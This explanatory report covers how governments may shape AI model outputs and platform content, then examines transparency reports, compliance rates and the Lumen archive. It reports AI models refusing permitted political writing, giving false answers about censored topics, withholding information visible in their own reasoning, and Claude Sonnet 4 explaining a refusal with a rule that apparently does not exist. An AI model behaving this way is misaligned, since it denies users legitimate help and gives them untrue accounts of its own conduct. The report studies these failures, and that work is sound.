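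Finally, Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, answers in the country's own language tended to favour the people in power more strongly, compared with answers in English. This is only a correlation, and the researchers admit that each of their six studies has other possible explanations. For example, people who write in a language may like their government more than foreigners do. But that would not easily explain why scripted news shifted Llama further than other state-controlled news on the same events.

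Most of the commercial models in the published study are no longer in service, so the researchers repeated their analyses on newer ones, including GPT-5.5. Their result for 38 countries, published in Good Authority, looks much the same. They write in that article that they have "no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence" the output of language models. Governments wrote this material to persuade their own citizens, and the models learned from it incidentally. The researchers expect governments to start trying to influence models deliberately, if they haven't already.

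Bladon and Bent (2026) argue in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* that the slant comes from post-training rather than pretraining. They gave seven small open models, before and after post-training, descriptions of incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral even though its pretraining text was mostly Chinese, but after post-training it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction expected from their developer's home country, with the Western models moving against China. Seven models are too few to rule out chance, and only Qwen clearly favoured China after post-training.

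The two findings are compatible, because Bladon and Bent asked models to take sides in a conflict, while Waight and colleagues asked them to describe a government. Bladon and Bent also accept that their multiple-choice test could miss a bias that a model has but doesn't express before post-training. Before any post-training, all seven of their models leaned at least slightly more towards China in Chinese than in English, as expected from the *Nature* study. Models may learn the associations in pretraining, and post-training may then determine how strongly their answers express them. Checking this for a particular model requires the version from before post-training, which the developers of the leading closed models don't release.

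### Chinese models and known rules

Chinese models offer a useful comparison because the legal pressure on their developers is public. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked.

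When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu tested several explanations other than government influence. If Chinese training text alone caused the refusals, the Chinese models should refuse far less in English. They did refuse less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If weaker technology or different customers were responsible, that gap should also appear on less sensitive subjects, but it mostly shrank there. The timing is also consistent with regulation as a cause. The version of ChatGLM they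 tested came out before China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, and it refused much less than the later models. But ChatGLM has academic origins, which might explain its openness, and Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

The researchers do not name a cause even in this case, which has a published law, a regulator that audits models, and refusals on just the subjects the law covers. The most direct evidence in their article is the regulator's public account of a change to training data that it had required. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that, during its 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web text. The BaiChuan model in the study dated from 2023, so this change can't explain its refusals, and no set of questions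 would have revealed who asked for the change.

Tests can sometimes show where a restriction is applied. *R1dacted* (2025) examined DeepSeek's R1 model running locally rather than through the company's website. The model still refused some questions about China or gave stock positive answers, so the restriction was in the model itself. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Kimi K2.6 refused 20 financial questions when the researchers used its developer's own service, but answered all 20 through another provider. Eight of the questions concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. The likely cause is a clumsy output filter on the developer's service. Researchers who tested only one of the services would have blamed the model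 or missed the filter.

### Why a refusal doesn't reveal its cause

In the Board's test, Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer criticising the King of Thailand. Several different causes could have given the user the same refusal. The model's training data may have included many news stories about people jailed for insulting the monarchy and little Thai criticism of the king. Google may have trained the model to avoid putting users in danger, and that caution may have carried over to protests in places where protesters get arrested. Google may have decided, without anyone asking, that its models should respect local laws. Or a Thai official may have asked Google to make the model refuse such requests.

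These causes can also combine. Officials may press a company for years over its other products, and the company may then write a careful policy for its model before anyone mentions the model. It's not obvious whether that policy should count as the company's own.

The results make some explanations less likely. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the critical requests about restrictive jurisdictions, while its Gemini 3 Flash refused none. If Google had agreed to a government's demand or adopted a firm policy across its models, both would probably refuse such requests. An accident of training seems more plausible, though Google could have treated the two models differently. American models were also cautious about China, but China has blocked ChatGPT since 2023, so its government can't threaten to cut off OpenAI's users there. A direct demand is therefore less likely, but still possible,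 because a company may have Chinese investors or suppliers, or hope to enter the market later.

Better controls can narrow down the possible explanations further. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with information operations, found that Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones. Good safety training could explain this, but so could censorship. The researchers then added 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, and concluded that censorship accounted for part of the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models. A tester could do something similar for Thailand by asking about an invented kingdom with an equally harsh law. If the model refused that request too, general caution would be a better explanation than a favour to the Thai court. Even then, the developer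 could have trained in a general rule because of a demand from one real government.

The Oversight Board collected many models' explanations for their refusals and found them unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, and on one occasion its explanation was that its rule covered "any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The Board found no sign that rules like this existed. A model generates its explanation as plausible text, like the rest of its answer, and has no record of its own training. When Gemini 3 Pro cites Thai law, that shows it has learned about the law and associates it with refusing, but not that anyone at Google told it to obey the law.

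The reasoning that some models write before they answer helps a little more. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers and found sensitive material in the reasoning that the answers left out. This is good evidence that the model had the information and withheld it, but it doesn't identify who wanted the information withheld. *R1dacted* also found that R1 often skipped the reasoning when it gave a censored reply.

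### Effects without demands, and demands without effects

Testers also find only what they think to ask about. Vietnam's government, for example, wanted less discussion of one traffic incident on Threads, a subject few foreign researchers would have thought to test. A similar request to an AI developer could succeed completely without changing the Board's results. Tests also cannot detect demands that a company refuses, which matter to the public too because they show what a government is trying to do and which companies resist.

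Evidence of a demand must come from a record of it, such as a letter, a contract, a regulator's notice or notes of a meeting. The company usually has one, and sometimes the government publishes its own, as China's regulator did. A dated record would also make the tests much more informative. If a developer disclosed that a ministry had complained about its model in May, researchers could compare versions from before and after the complaint, provided someone had saved the earlier answers or the earlier model was still available. Without a date, they can only compare countries and guess at the cause of any differences.

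Influence absorbed from training data is different because it may leave no record. ChatGPT could describe Turkmenistan's leaders more favorably in Turkmen than in English without anyone in their government having contacted OpenAI. OpenAI could truthfully report that it had received no demands from Turkmenistan, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the government had not influenced the answers. Only information about the training data, or tests in the relevant language, would reveal the influence.

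## What have platform transparency reports shown, and what have they left out?

Platforms have published counts of government demands for more than fifteen years, so there is now some evidence about how complete and useful those counts are. The best evidence comes from Twitter, now X, where outsiders could search for withheld posts and compare what they found with the company's figures.

### From voluntary reports to a legal duty

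In its first report, in 2010, Google disclosed more than 1,200 requests from 36 jurisdictions. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Brazil alone made 398 requests, which named over 19,000 items. Twitter published its first report in 2012. Many other companies, including Facebook, began reporting after Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's surveillance practices in 2013. The digital rights group Access Now counted six companies with reports in 2012, over 60 in 2015 and 88 by 2021.

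Twitter's early removal figures counted only legal requests that led it to withhold content or take no action. Twitter later said in *Providing more transparency into legal requests to remove content* that it would also count legal requests that led it to remove content under its own terms of service. This was a big change because such removals turned out to be very common.

The EU's Digital Services Act then made part of this reporting mandatory. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year, including on orders from member states' authorities. Nineteen platforms took part in the first round. Zornetta (2024), in *Is The Digital Services Act Truly A Transparency Machine?*, compared 19 services' reports from before and after the requirement began and found both progress and persistent problems. The EU has since introduced common machine-readable formats,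 which should make comparison easier. But the requirement doesn't extend beyond the EU, so figures for Vietnam or Saudi Arabia still depend largely on what each company chooses to publish.

### Google's report, column by column

Of the large reports, Google's gives the most information about who makes the requests. Urman and Makhortykh (2023), in *How transparent are transparency reports?*, examined 13 reports from ten companies and found that only Google identified the public body behind each request. Maynard, a primary author of the Greater China part of Google's report for ten years, describes the detailed format Google adopted in 2019 in *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google*.

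| Column | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Country | One of 160 countries |
| Requesting body | Courts, police, data protection authorities, the military and others |
| Product | One of 42 Google products, such as Search, YouTube or Maps |
| Reason | One of 22 categories, such as defamation, national security or government criticism |
| Items | The number of web addresses, videos, accounts and so on that the request names |
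| Action taken | Removed on legal grounds, removed under Google's policies, already removed, not found, not enough information, or no action |

Google's table may list a court as the requesting body even if the court never told Google to do anything. This is because Google counts court orders that people or agencies attach to their requests, and many of these orders are directed at someone else, such as the person who wrote the post.

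The reason column is the closest Google comes to giving a legal basis. Google's staff choose a category based on what the agency or court wrote rather than citing a statute, so "national security" may cover very different laws in Russia and France. Readers can still count the requests that Google classed as government criticism. Meta cites specific laws in its case studies, such as Article 6 of Saudi Arabia's Anti-Cybercrime Law, but publishes case studies for only some of the demands it receives.

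The most useful distinction in the last column is between removals on legal grounds and removals under Google's own policies, because Google's figures include referrals.

### The latest figures

Voronoi (2026), a site that publishes data graphics, puts Google's total for the first half of 2025 at about 25,000. It calls these "items" in one sentence and compares them with about 1,000 "requests" from 2011 in the next. Since one request can name many items, it is safer to treat the figure as a rough indication of scale than as a measure of growth.

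Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a far larger total of over 27 million restrictions under local law on Facebook and Instagram in the second half of 2025, down from over 35 million in the first half. Meta attributes the drop to its software blocking somewhat less content in Indonesia, one of a few countries whose laws oblige it to restrict content automatically and at scale. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that governments made fewer demands, since the software can block a post without any official having looked at it. Meta also counts a post once for each country where it is restricted, so one post can add several restrictions to the total.

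X publishes the number of legal demands to remove or withhold content, the number of accounts they name and an overall compliance rate. It reports separately on the EU's terrorist content rules, under which it must act within one hour of a valid order. X's *TERREG Report 2025* lists three accounts and 12 posts removed under such orders in all of 2025. Those 15 removals fall under one EU law, while Meta's 27 million fall under local laws everywhere, so the difference doesn't show that governments rarely ask X to remove content.

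### Comparing countries and spotting surges

Even rough counts can reveal a sudden change. In the first half of 2012, government removal requests to Google rose by 71%, from 1,048 to 1,791. The Verge's *Google’s transparency report shows big increase in government takedown requests* (2012) attributed the vast majority of the rise to Turkey, whose requests jumped from 45 to 456, but Turkey's increase accounts for only a little over half of the 743 extra requests.

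Turkey also stood out on Twitter, accounting for almost 90% of all the content that the platform restricted locally in the second half of 2015, according to Freedom House's *Turkey*. Journalists' groups could use such data to quantify a problem they already knew about. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *How Turkey silences journalists online, one removal request at a time* (2018) drew on Twitter's reports to show that 13 countries had used withholding since 2012. It also reported that over 1.5 million tweets by journalists and media outlets were hidden from readers in Turkey, a figure that presumably includes everything withheld accounts had posted.

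The reports also showed that some democracies had asked for political content to be removed. Bloom's *Google Reports 'Alarming Rise' in Censorship Requests* quotes Dorothy Chou, a Google policy analyst, who wrote that the company had hoped the political requests in its first data were an aberration and now knew they weren't. Spanish regulators, for example, had asked Google to remove 270 links to blogs and articles critical of public figures, and Google refused.

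A high count doesn't necessarily indicate political censorship, though. Tech Newsday's *Twitter Gets Record Number Of Govt Demands For Content Removal* reported that Twitter received a record 43,387 legal demands, naming 196,878 accounts, in a six-month period before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Japan, Russia, Turkey, India and South Korea made 95% of the demands. Japan made the most, and the Oversight Board counts it among the countries that permit political criticism. A reader would need to see the demands, or the reasons for them, to tell whether Japan's were similar to Russia's.

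### Why a compliance rate can mislead

Readers often use compliance rates to judge how readily a company gives in. *A Dataset of State-Censored Tweets* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2021) reports that Twitter complied with 31.2% of about 42,200 demands in the first half of 2020. Reddit complied with 41 of 110, or 37%, in 2019. Twitter's rate in its later record period was 54%. These rates aren't enough to conclude that Twitter resisted more than Reddit and then weakened.

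Suppose a company receives ten government demands. Nine of them name one post each, and the tenth names 5,000 posts. If the company grants the nine small demands and refuses the large one, it has complied with 90% of demands but hidden only nine of 5,009 posts, or about 0.2%. If it does the opposite, it has complied with 10% of demands and hidden 99.8% of the posts. The usual compliance rate is the share of demands granted, so it would make the company look more resistant to the government in the second case, even though it hid almost all the posts.

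Partial compliance adds another complication. In August 2026, besides the Saudi order covering 183 items, Meta described a demand from Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security to restrict 100 Facebook pages and profiles. They belonged to overseas political organisations and activists who criticise the government. Meta temporarily restricted 23 in Vietnam and left the other 77 alone. It acted on all 183 Saudi items, removing 92 under its own rules and withholding 91. From these two demands one can calculate three rates:

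| Method | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Demands on which Meta took any action | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Items removed or withheld | 206 of 283 | 73% |
| Items withheld under local law | 114 of 283 | 40% |

None of the three is wrong, but a company would choose the last to look firm or the first to please a regulator.

Counting items instead of demands helps, but items also differ in size. *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)* (2025) examined 38 Russian propaganda accounts that Twitter withheld across the EU and the UK in March 2022. The accounts later posted at least 123,685 tweets, which most Europeans could not see. A report that counts only accounts would list these as 38, the same as 38 accounts with one post each.

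In 2019, Google began calculating its rate as a percentage of items instead of requests, so its earlier and later rates aren't comparable. Rates also depend on whether content that was already gone counts as removed, as it does in Maynard's removal rate. In the French sports case, Google delisted 78 of 115 web addresses and had previously delisted the other 37, so its compliance rate could be 68% or 100%, depending on whether the 37 count as removed.

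### Checking Twitter's numbers

All these calculations assume that the company counted correctly. Twitter was unusually easy to check because it attached a list of countries to each withheld tweet and let outsiders download the data, so researchers could collect tweets in bulk and search for the withheld ones.

In *Known Unknowns* (2015), Rima Tanash and colleagues at Rice University and the University of Houston compared Twitter's reported figures for Turkey with the withheld tweets they could find themselves. Twitter had reported withholding 183 tweets in Turkey in the first half of 2014 and 1,820 in the second. According to a summary by Lantern, which develops software for getting around censorship, the researchers collected 17 million tweets from within Turkey and found that 3,258 had been withheld, more than Twitter had reported for the whole year. They then looked at the followers of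 the censored accounts, which brought the total to 171,652. The Daily Dot quoted their conclusion that Twitter "radically under-reports censored tweets in Turkey". Twitter said it reported every blocked tweet it legally could.

Part of the gap may come from different counting methods. When Twitter withholds a whole account, it can report one account, while a researcher who collects that account's tweets will find hundreds of withheld posts. The follow-up study by Tanash, Chen and colleagues, *The Decline of Social Media Censorship and the Rise of Self-Censorship*, had a narrower official figure for comparison. For the second half of 2016, Twitter reported 489 withheld tweets in Turkey from accounts it had not withheld entirely. According to Lantern's summary, the researchers found 6,402 withheld tweets from the same months, about 13 times as many. If their figure also excludes tweets from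 fully withheld accounts, the counting method can't explain the difference.

Elmas and colleagues extended the search to every country. In a public archive of 1% of all tweets from September 2011 to June 2020, they found 583,437 withheld tweets from 155,715 users. Twitter reported withholding 28,370 individual tweets and 3,215 accounts from 2012 to July 2020. Turkey, Germany, France, India and Russia were responsible for 98% of the withheld tweets in the archive.

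The two totals differ so much partly because they measure different things. The archive's withheld tweets include 378,286 retweets, and many of the rest came from accounts that Twitter had withheld entirely. When the researchers checked again in December 2020, 168,234 of the tweets still withheld came from accounts that were not themselves withheld. That is about six times Twitter's figure, from a 1% sample. Retweets may inflate this count too, since one widely shared withheld post can appear hundreds of times.

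A fairer comparison is between whole accounts. Elmas and colleagues found 4,301 withheld accounts, while Twitter had reported 3,215. Some of the 4,301 are inferences. If an account's retweet of a harmless post was withheld while the original stayed visible, the researchers assumed that Twitter had withheld the whole account. (They noticed this pattern in retweets of Twitter's founder, Jack Dorsey, whom no government had much reason to censor.) Their list was also incomplete, because it contained only 80% of the accounts on a list compiled by BuzzFeed journalists before they merged the two. So Twitter probably did undercount withheld accounts, but the true total was a third or somewhat more above its figure, a much smaller gap than for tweets.

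Researchers cannot do a comparable search for content that a company deletes. Over the same years, Twitter removed 97,987 accounts altogether after legal requests, about 30 times as many as it withheld. Those accounts disappeared from the data researchers could search, and the only record of them is Twitter's own count.

Urman and Makhortykh checked which figures the reports contain, not whether those figures are accurate. They compared the reports with the Santa Clara Principles, a list of recommended disclosures that academics and human rights groups drew up. Nearly all the reports gave the number of government requests by country and how many the company had granted. But none of the 13 separated requests that cited the law from referrals, which cite the company's own rules, so readers couldn't tell how many referrals the companies had received.

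### Referrals and the drill music case

A British case shows how much transparency reports can leave out. In January 2022 London's Metropolitan Police emailed Meta and asked it to review all content containing "Secrets Not Safe", a track by the rapper Chinx (OS). The track is drill, a genre of rap whose lyrics often describe street violence in detail. The police supplied background about gang murders and said the track could provoke retaliation, but they didn't base the request on a breach of the law. Meta's specialists concluded that one verse referred to a 2017 shooting and was a veiled threat, which Meta's rules prohibit.

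Meta removed the clip from an Instagram account that promoted British music, along with 52 posts from other accounts, including the rapper's own. Its matching software then removed another 112. The music account's user appealed, and a reviewer who hadn't seen the police's information found nothing wrong and restored the clip. Eight days later, after a second police request, Meta removed it again. The penalty on Chinx's account led Meta to disable it and eventually permanently delete it. Meta told the user who had appealed that the clip had broken its rules, but not that the police had asked about it.

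The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) overturned Meta's decision because it found no credible threat in the lyrics. One email had led to more than 160 removals but added nothing to Meta's figures, which leave out referrals.

The Board sent the police a freedom of information request to find out how often this happened. The police first reported 286 requests to social media and streaming companies over 12 months, then corrected the number to 992 in January 2023. All 992 concerned drill music, and they resulted in 879 removals. Meta received 28 of the requests and removed content in 24 cases. The companies granted almost nine in ten requests, although companies are free to refuse a removal request that cites no law.

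The police have since released figures for YouTube that are hard to reconcile. In a 2025 freedom of information response, the Metropolitan Police listed 976 drill and rap videos that it had referred to YouTube between April 2020 and December 2024, of which YouTube removed about 90%. DJ Mag's *Police are taking down more UK drill and rap videos than ever* had earlier reported 1,825 requests to YouTube in a single year, also from a freedom of information response. The two releases may define a request differently. If the company also published a record of these requests, it would help settle such questions, and in many countries the police would not have had to release any figures.

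Meta has argued that counting referrals would be of limited use because officials can also report posts with the same button as any other user, and the company then doesn't know that a government is involved. That limitation is real, but it doesn't apply to an email from the Metropolitan Police to Meta's staff. Automattic's *Government Takedown Demands* explains that WordPress.com counts all removal requests from government agencies, including those that cite only its own terms. Google also counts all such requests.

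Informal pressure on a company's rules is even harder to count. If officials persuade a platform to define "veiled threat" more broadly, the platform will remove thousands of posts under its revised policy without anyone having requested those individual removals. In 2014, Motherboard reported a related worry among civil liberties experts. Governments and platforms often want the same posts removed, and removals under a platform's own terms were nearly impossible to trace at the time.

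### What Meta changed after the Öcalan case

Even before the drill case, the Oversight Board had asked Meta to report referrals. In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States invited people to discuss the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), whom Turkey has imprisoned since 1999. Meta, then called Facebook, removed the post as support for a dangerous individual. The company had an internal exception for discussing prison conditions but had lost track of it for three years.

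In its *Öcalan's isolation* decision, the Oversight Board said it had no reason to believe that a government had referred the post in question, but it was troubled that neither the user nor the Board would have been told if one had. It recommended that Meta tell users when a removal followed a government request, and that Meta publish the number and outcome of government requests based on Meta's own rules.

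Meta has largely acted on the first recommendation, a change the Oversight Board dates to 2024. When Meta restricts content because of a legal request from a government or court, it now usually tells the user which authority sent the request. Meta's Louise Turner reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026) that notification rates rose over one year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, and approached 100% for content restricted under local law.

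Two significant gaps remain. Meta doesn't send notices naming the authority in Mexico, Costa Rica, Colombia, Argentina, Brazil, Hong Kong or India, which it attributes mainly to legal obligations and regulatory considerations. India was among the five countries with the most withheld tweets. Turner's figures concern formal reports alleging that content broke local law, so it is unclear whether a user in Chinx's position would now be told that the police were involved.

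Meta has done much less on the second recommendation. In its update for the second half of 2025, it marked the recommendation as complete and said it would provide no further updates. It pointed to its case studies and to its reports for the EU and Turkey, which were prompted by regulation and include requests from authorities there. There is still no regular count of referrals from police in Britain, India or Brazil, so "complete" seems generous.

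### How Twitter stopped reporting and X resumed

Platforms can also stop reporting. Twitter (now X) stopped publishing regular updates after its change of ownership in 2022, and in early 2024 Bommasani and colleagues noted that X no longer updated its transparency centre. They described this as part of a steep decline since 2021 in new voluntary reporting by major platforms.

The EU's rules kept some information coming in the meantime. X's report from the first round under the Digital Services Act showed that it had at most two content moderators whose primary language was Polish, Dutch or Hebrew, compared with over 2,000 for English. X has since resumed publishing global figures, including a report for 2025. Its headline compliance rate combines withheld accounts, withheld posts and accounts removed under X's own terms, so a higher rate could mean that X was obeying more foreign laws or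 enforcing its own rules more strictly. The episode is a fairly strong argument against relying on goodwill, because X stopped publishing the figures after a decade of doing so, soon after demands had reached a record.

### Do the reports change anyone's behaviour?

Some critics think the reports may do harm by making censorship look routine. A company that publishes 27 million restrictions every six months can look accountable when it might be giving in to demands it ought to fight. Urman and Makhortykh describe several versions of this objection. Reports can let a company demonstrate its obedience to a repressive government, or distract the public with procedural detail, which one scholar calls "transparency-washing". Parsons, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, warned that they might end up "coaching governments on how to compel information from firms", since a ministry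 can see which kinds of request succeed.

Parsons also provides the best evidence on the other side. In *The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports* (2017; journal version 2019), he assessed telecommunications companies' reports using an established model for judging disclosure policies. He found the reports somewhat effective because they had led to changes in corporate behaviour. But he found that companies won't necessarily produce comparable reports when there is little political pressure on them, and that even comparable reports "may conceal as much as they reveal". The warning about coaching concerns demands for customers' information. A telecoms company deciding whether to hand over a customer's records is in a rather different position from a platform that could lose access to a whole country, so his finding may not carry over to content removal.

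Most of the documented changes at platforms concern disclosure itself. Twitter revised its reports after civil society groups published a guide to good practice, and WordPress and Apple advertised their high scores in a ranking by the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Meta's new notices are a more substantial improvement for users, but they followed a recommendation from the Oversight Board, to which Meta is obliged to respond. The Board made the recommendation because Meta wasn't telling users when a government had been involved. Google's *Our Content Removal Transparency Report for January to June 2021* describes how the company tries to narrow demands that are too broad. Google may do this partly because it will have to publish the result, but it might well do the same without a report.

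There is even less evidence that publication restrains governments. In 2012, news outlets reported a surge in Turkey's requests to Google. Three years later Turkey dominated Twitter's figures, fined the company about $51,000 for refusing to remove what it called terrorist propaganda, and temporarily blocked Twitter, Facebook and YouTube until they restricted particular posts and accounts. It was still among the five governments that made the most requests when Twitter's total reached its record. Publicity does not seem to have deterred Turkey. It might do more in a democracy, where opposition parties and newspapers can use the figures, but nobody has shown that Spain's regulators, for example, asked for less after the figures were published.

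This kind of evidence is hard to get because a good test would compare a government's demands before and after a company began to publish them, and usually nobody recorded the earlier demands. Rising totals don't prove that reports fail, because the platforms gained users and several countries passed new laws in the same years. Falling totals are also ambiguous. Tanash and colleagues found that after the failed coup of 2016 in Turkey, government-ordered censorship of Twitter fell there, but more people deleted their own tweets.

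## What does the Lumen database add to company reports?

A transparency report gives the number of demands a company received, but readers rarely see the demands themselves. Lumen is a searchable public archive of requests to remove material from the web. Companies that receive these requests send it copies.

Wendy Seltzer founded the archive in 2002, under the name Chilling Effects, while she was a fellow at what is now Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. It dealt mainly with copyright at first. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 shields a website from liability for its users' copyright infringements if it removes material when a copyright owner complains. Harvard Law School explains in a history of the project that deleting the material is cheaper and safer for the website than investigating the complaint. People could therefore use copyright notices to remove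 material they simply disliked. These disputes seldom reached a court, so there was no public record of them. The project took the more neutral name Lumen in 2015.

According to its *About Us* page, Lumen had over 18 million notices at the end of 2021, covering almost 4.5 billion web addresses. Harvard Law School put the total at about 35 million by 2024, and Lumen expected to receive about 8 million notices that year. In 2019 the Berkman Klein Center announced that Arcadia, a charitable fund, would support the project for three years. The Center still lists Lumen among its projects, although Lumen's blog has a recent post titled "A New Home For Lumen".

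### From a ministry to the archive

On 21 January 2023 India's Ministry of Information and Broadcasting ordered Twitter to remove fifty tweets about the BBC documentary *India: The Modi Question*. The documentary criticised Prime Minister Narendra Modi's role in the 2002 riots in Gujarat, in which more than 1,000 people died. Members of parliament, journalists and news channels were among those who posted the tweets. Twitter withheld the tweets in India and sent the order to Lumen, which wrote about it on its blog.

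In Lumen's terms, the ministry was the sender, and Twitter was both the recipient and the submitter. The submitter decides what to share and can redact it first. For example, when a government agency asks Google to remove something, Google generally gives Lumen the agency's name, the web addresses, the country, the date, the agency's explanation and any attachments that aren't confidential. Lumen's software then removes email addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers, but Lumen usually keeps the sender's name, so readers can see which ministry made the demand.

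Visitors to the site can search the archive, but they have to enter an email address to see a full notice and can open only one a day. Lumen's *Researchers* describes how to apply for a key to its API, an interface that lets software query the database. With a key, a researcher can search by sender, date or any word in the text and download the results. Lumen generally gives keys only to people and non-profit organisations that plan to publish journalism, academic work or research on legislation. The records have fields for the sender, recipient, dates, country, web addresses and action taken, although some companies leave the last field blank.

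In a table of totals, the Indian order might appear as one demand naming fifty items. Google's table would add only a broad reason for the demand. Someone who reads the order can see that the ministry targeted members of parliament, and can consider whether the tweets broke any law. Researchers who distrust a company's counting method can also recount the documents using their own. But they can't work out a reliable total from Lumen alone, because it holds only what companies choose to send.

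### What people have found in it

In 2021, the journalist Aroon Deep used Lumen to show that the Indian government had requested the removal of hundreds of tweets criticising Modi's handling of COVID-19, according to Harvard Law School. Deep, who reported the story for the technology policy site Medianama, said that such notices were usually "the genesis of our stories about censorship". Twitter's totals for India would have shown a large number of demands, but not that these concerned the pandemic.

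The documents also made it possible to detect forgeries. In 2016 the law professor Eugene Volokh used Lumen to examine about 700 court orders that people had submitted to Google over four years. Nearly 200 were highly suspect, and he confirmed that 80 were forged. Some forgers crudely edited the names on genuine orders, while one company made a business of inventing orders. The Texas attorney general later prosecuted that company. Google could presumably have counted a forged order that fooled it as a real one in its published figures.

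A 2020 *Wall Street Journal* investigation found hundreds of cases of another kind of fraud. Someone who wants an article removed copies it to another website, gives the copy an earlier date and complains to Google that the original infringes copyright. In one case the fraudsters took over a Colorado woman's abandoned blog and filled it with backdated posts in Russian about a businessman with alleged ties to organised crime. They used the posts to file a complaint against a genuine investigation by a Ukrainian news outlet. After the *Journal* shared its findings, Google restored 52,000 links.

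This is a clearer practical result than anyone has shown for published totals. Still, Google had little reason to side with the fraudsters, whereas a platform that restores posts against a government's wishes may lose access to the country. Officials also seem to make little use of the archive. Adam Holland, Lumen's project manager, said that most requests for Google's data came from academics and that interest from the media and non-governmental organisations was growing, but that policymakers rarely asked (Berkman Klein Center, 2022).

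### Twitter under new ownership

Lumen proved especially useful after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The company had last published a transparency report that July, but its systems went on sending copies of demands to Lumen automatically, as Al Jazeera's *Twitter fulfilling more government censorship requests under Musk* explains. Rest of World, a non-profit publication that covers global technology, used these copies to compare Musk's first six months with the six months before. The Washington Times (2023) gives the main results:

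| | Six months before the takeover | 27 October 2022 to 26 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government requests | 547 | 971 |
| Twitter complied fully | 280 (51%) | 808 (83%) |
| Twitter complied partly | 241 (44%) | 154 (16%) |

Twitter gave no specific response for the other nine requests in the later period. Rest of World, as quoted by The Wire, found no outright refusals under Musk, compared with three in the previous six months and five in the six months before that.

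Coda Story's *From Turkey to India, Twitter offers censorship on demand* suggests a plausible cause, Musk's firing of most of the staff who checked whether government demands were legitimate. The figures fit that explanation, but they are an imperfect measure of censorship. The requests include demands for data to identify anonymous users as well as demands to remove posts, according to Rest of World (quoted in Gruber, 2023). Turkey made 491 of the 971 requests and Germany 255, so a change in the mix of countries could have raised the overall rate even if Twitter had treated each country as before. Twitter also recorded the outcomes itself. It very probably became more compliant, but it is hard to say by how much.

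The analysis also covered slightly less than six months, because Twitter stopped sending copies on 15 April, eleven days before the period ended. According to Techdirt's *Twitter Abruptly Stops Reporting On Gov’t Requests*, Lumen announced after the article appeared that Twitter had stopped deliberately and that its "data sharing policies are under review". Three years later, in May 2026, Lumen still listed the company, now X, as not sending anything. X's resumed reports give totals, but the public can no longer read the demands through Lumen.

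### Gaps in the archive

Of the 25 past and present contributors that Lumen lists, 15 have stopped or paused their contributions, including YouTube, Reddit and Automattic. Most of the rest share only copyright notices, which are very numerous. Google Search alone processed over five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Lumen now depends mainly on Google and Meta for government demands, although Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services for websites, also shares court orders. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has paused its contributions but publishes government takedown requests in its own public repository.

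Google doesn't share court orders attached to requests from the EU. When it can't share a demand, it sometimes links to a placeholder entry, so readers at least know that something is missing. Google sends Lumen copies of requests whether or not it acts on them, so an entry doesn't show that Google removed anything. Lumen also doesn't check that notices are genuine, so forged court orders could sit in the archive until Volokh examined them.

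Meta's policy is to publish all government and court takedown orders, each with a summary of how Meta responded, unless doing so would endanger someone, invade their privacy or break the law. Lumen says that in practice Meta shares some of them. The policy covers orders, so it probably excludes referrals such as the London police's email about a drill track. A document archive could hold referrals just as easily, but only if companies agreed to send them.

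### Does publishing a notice defeat its purpose?

Readers can use a notice that lists pirated films to find them. Copyright owners worried that people were using Lumen as a directory, and Google makes this easier by linking to the notice from search pages where it has removed a result. Lumen replies that a notice is "meaningless" for research without the location of the material and the name of the person complaining. It asks search engines not to index its notices. If a site is likely to host defamation or intimate images, Lumen may show full addresses only to researchers.

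In 2020 Lumen also began hiding more of each notice from users who aren't logged in. Hacking But Legal's *Lumen’s Quiet Veto on DMCA Abuse Investigations* reports that Holland defended the change as a way to deter people looking for pirated material and to reduce the staff's workload. He said researchers' access would "in no way" suffer.

The same article gives a reason to doubt this. In February 2026 its author asked for an API key to investigate one prolific sender of copyright notices. Lumen replied the next day that the plans did not "align with Lumen's current goals and mission", and did not answer a request to explain. Its terms allow it to refuse access for any reason. This is only the applicant's account, and one refusal doesn't show that Lumen protects anybody. But a reporter without a key can open only one full notice a day, so reading 1,000 would take almost three years.

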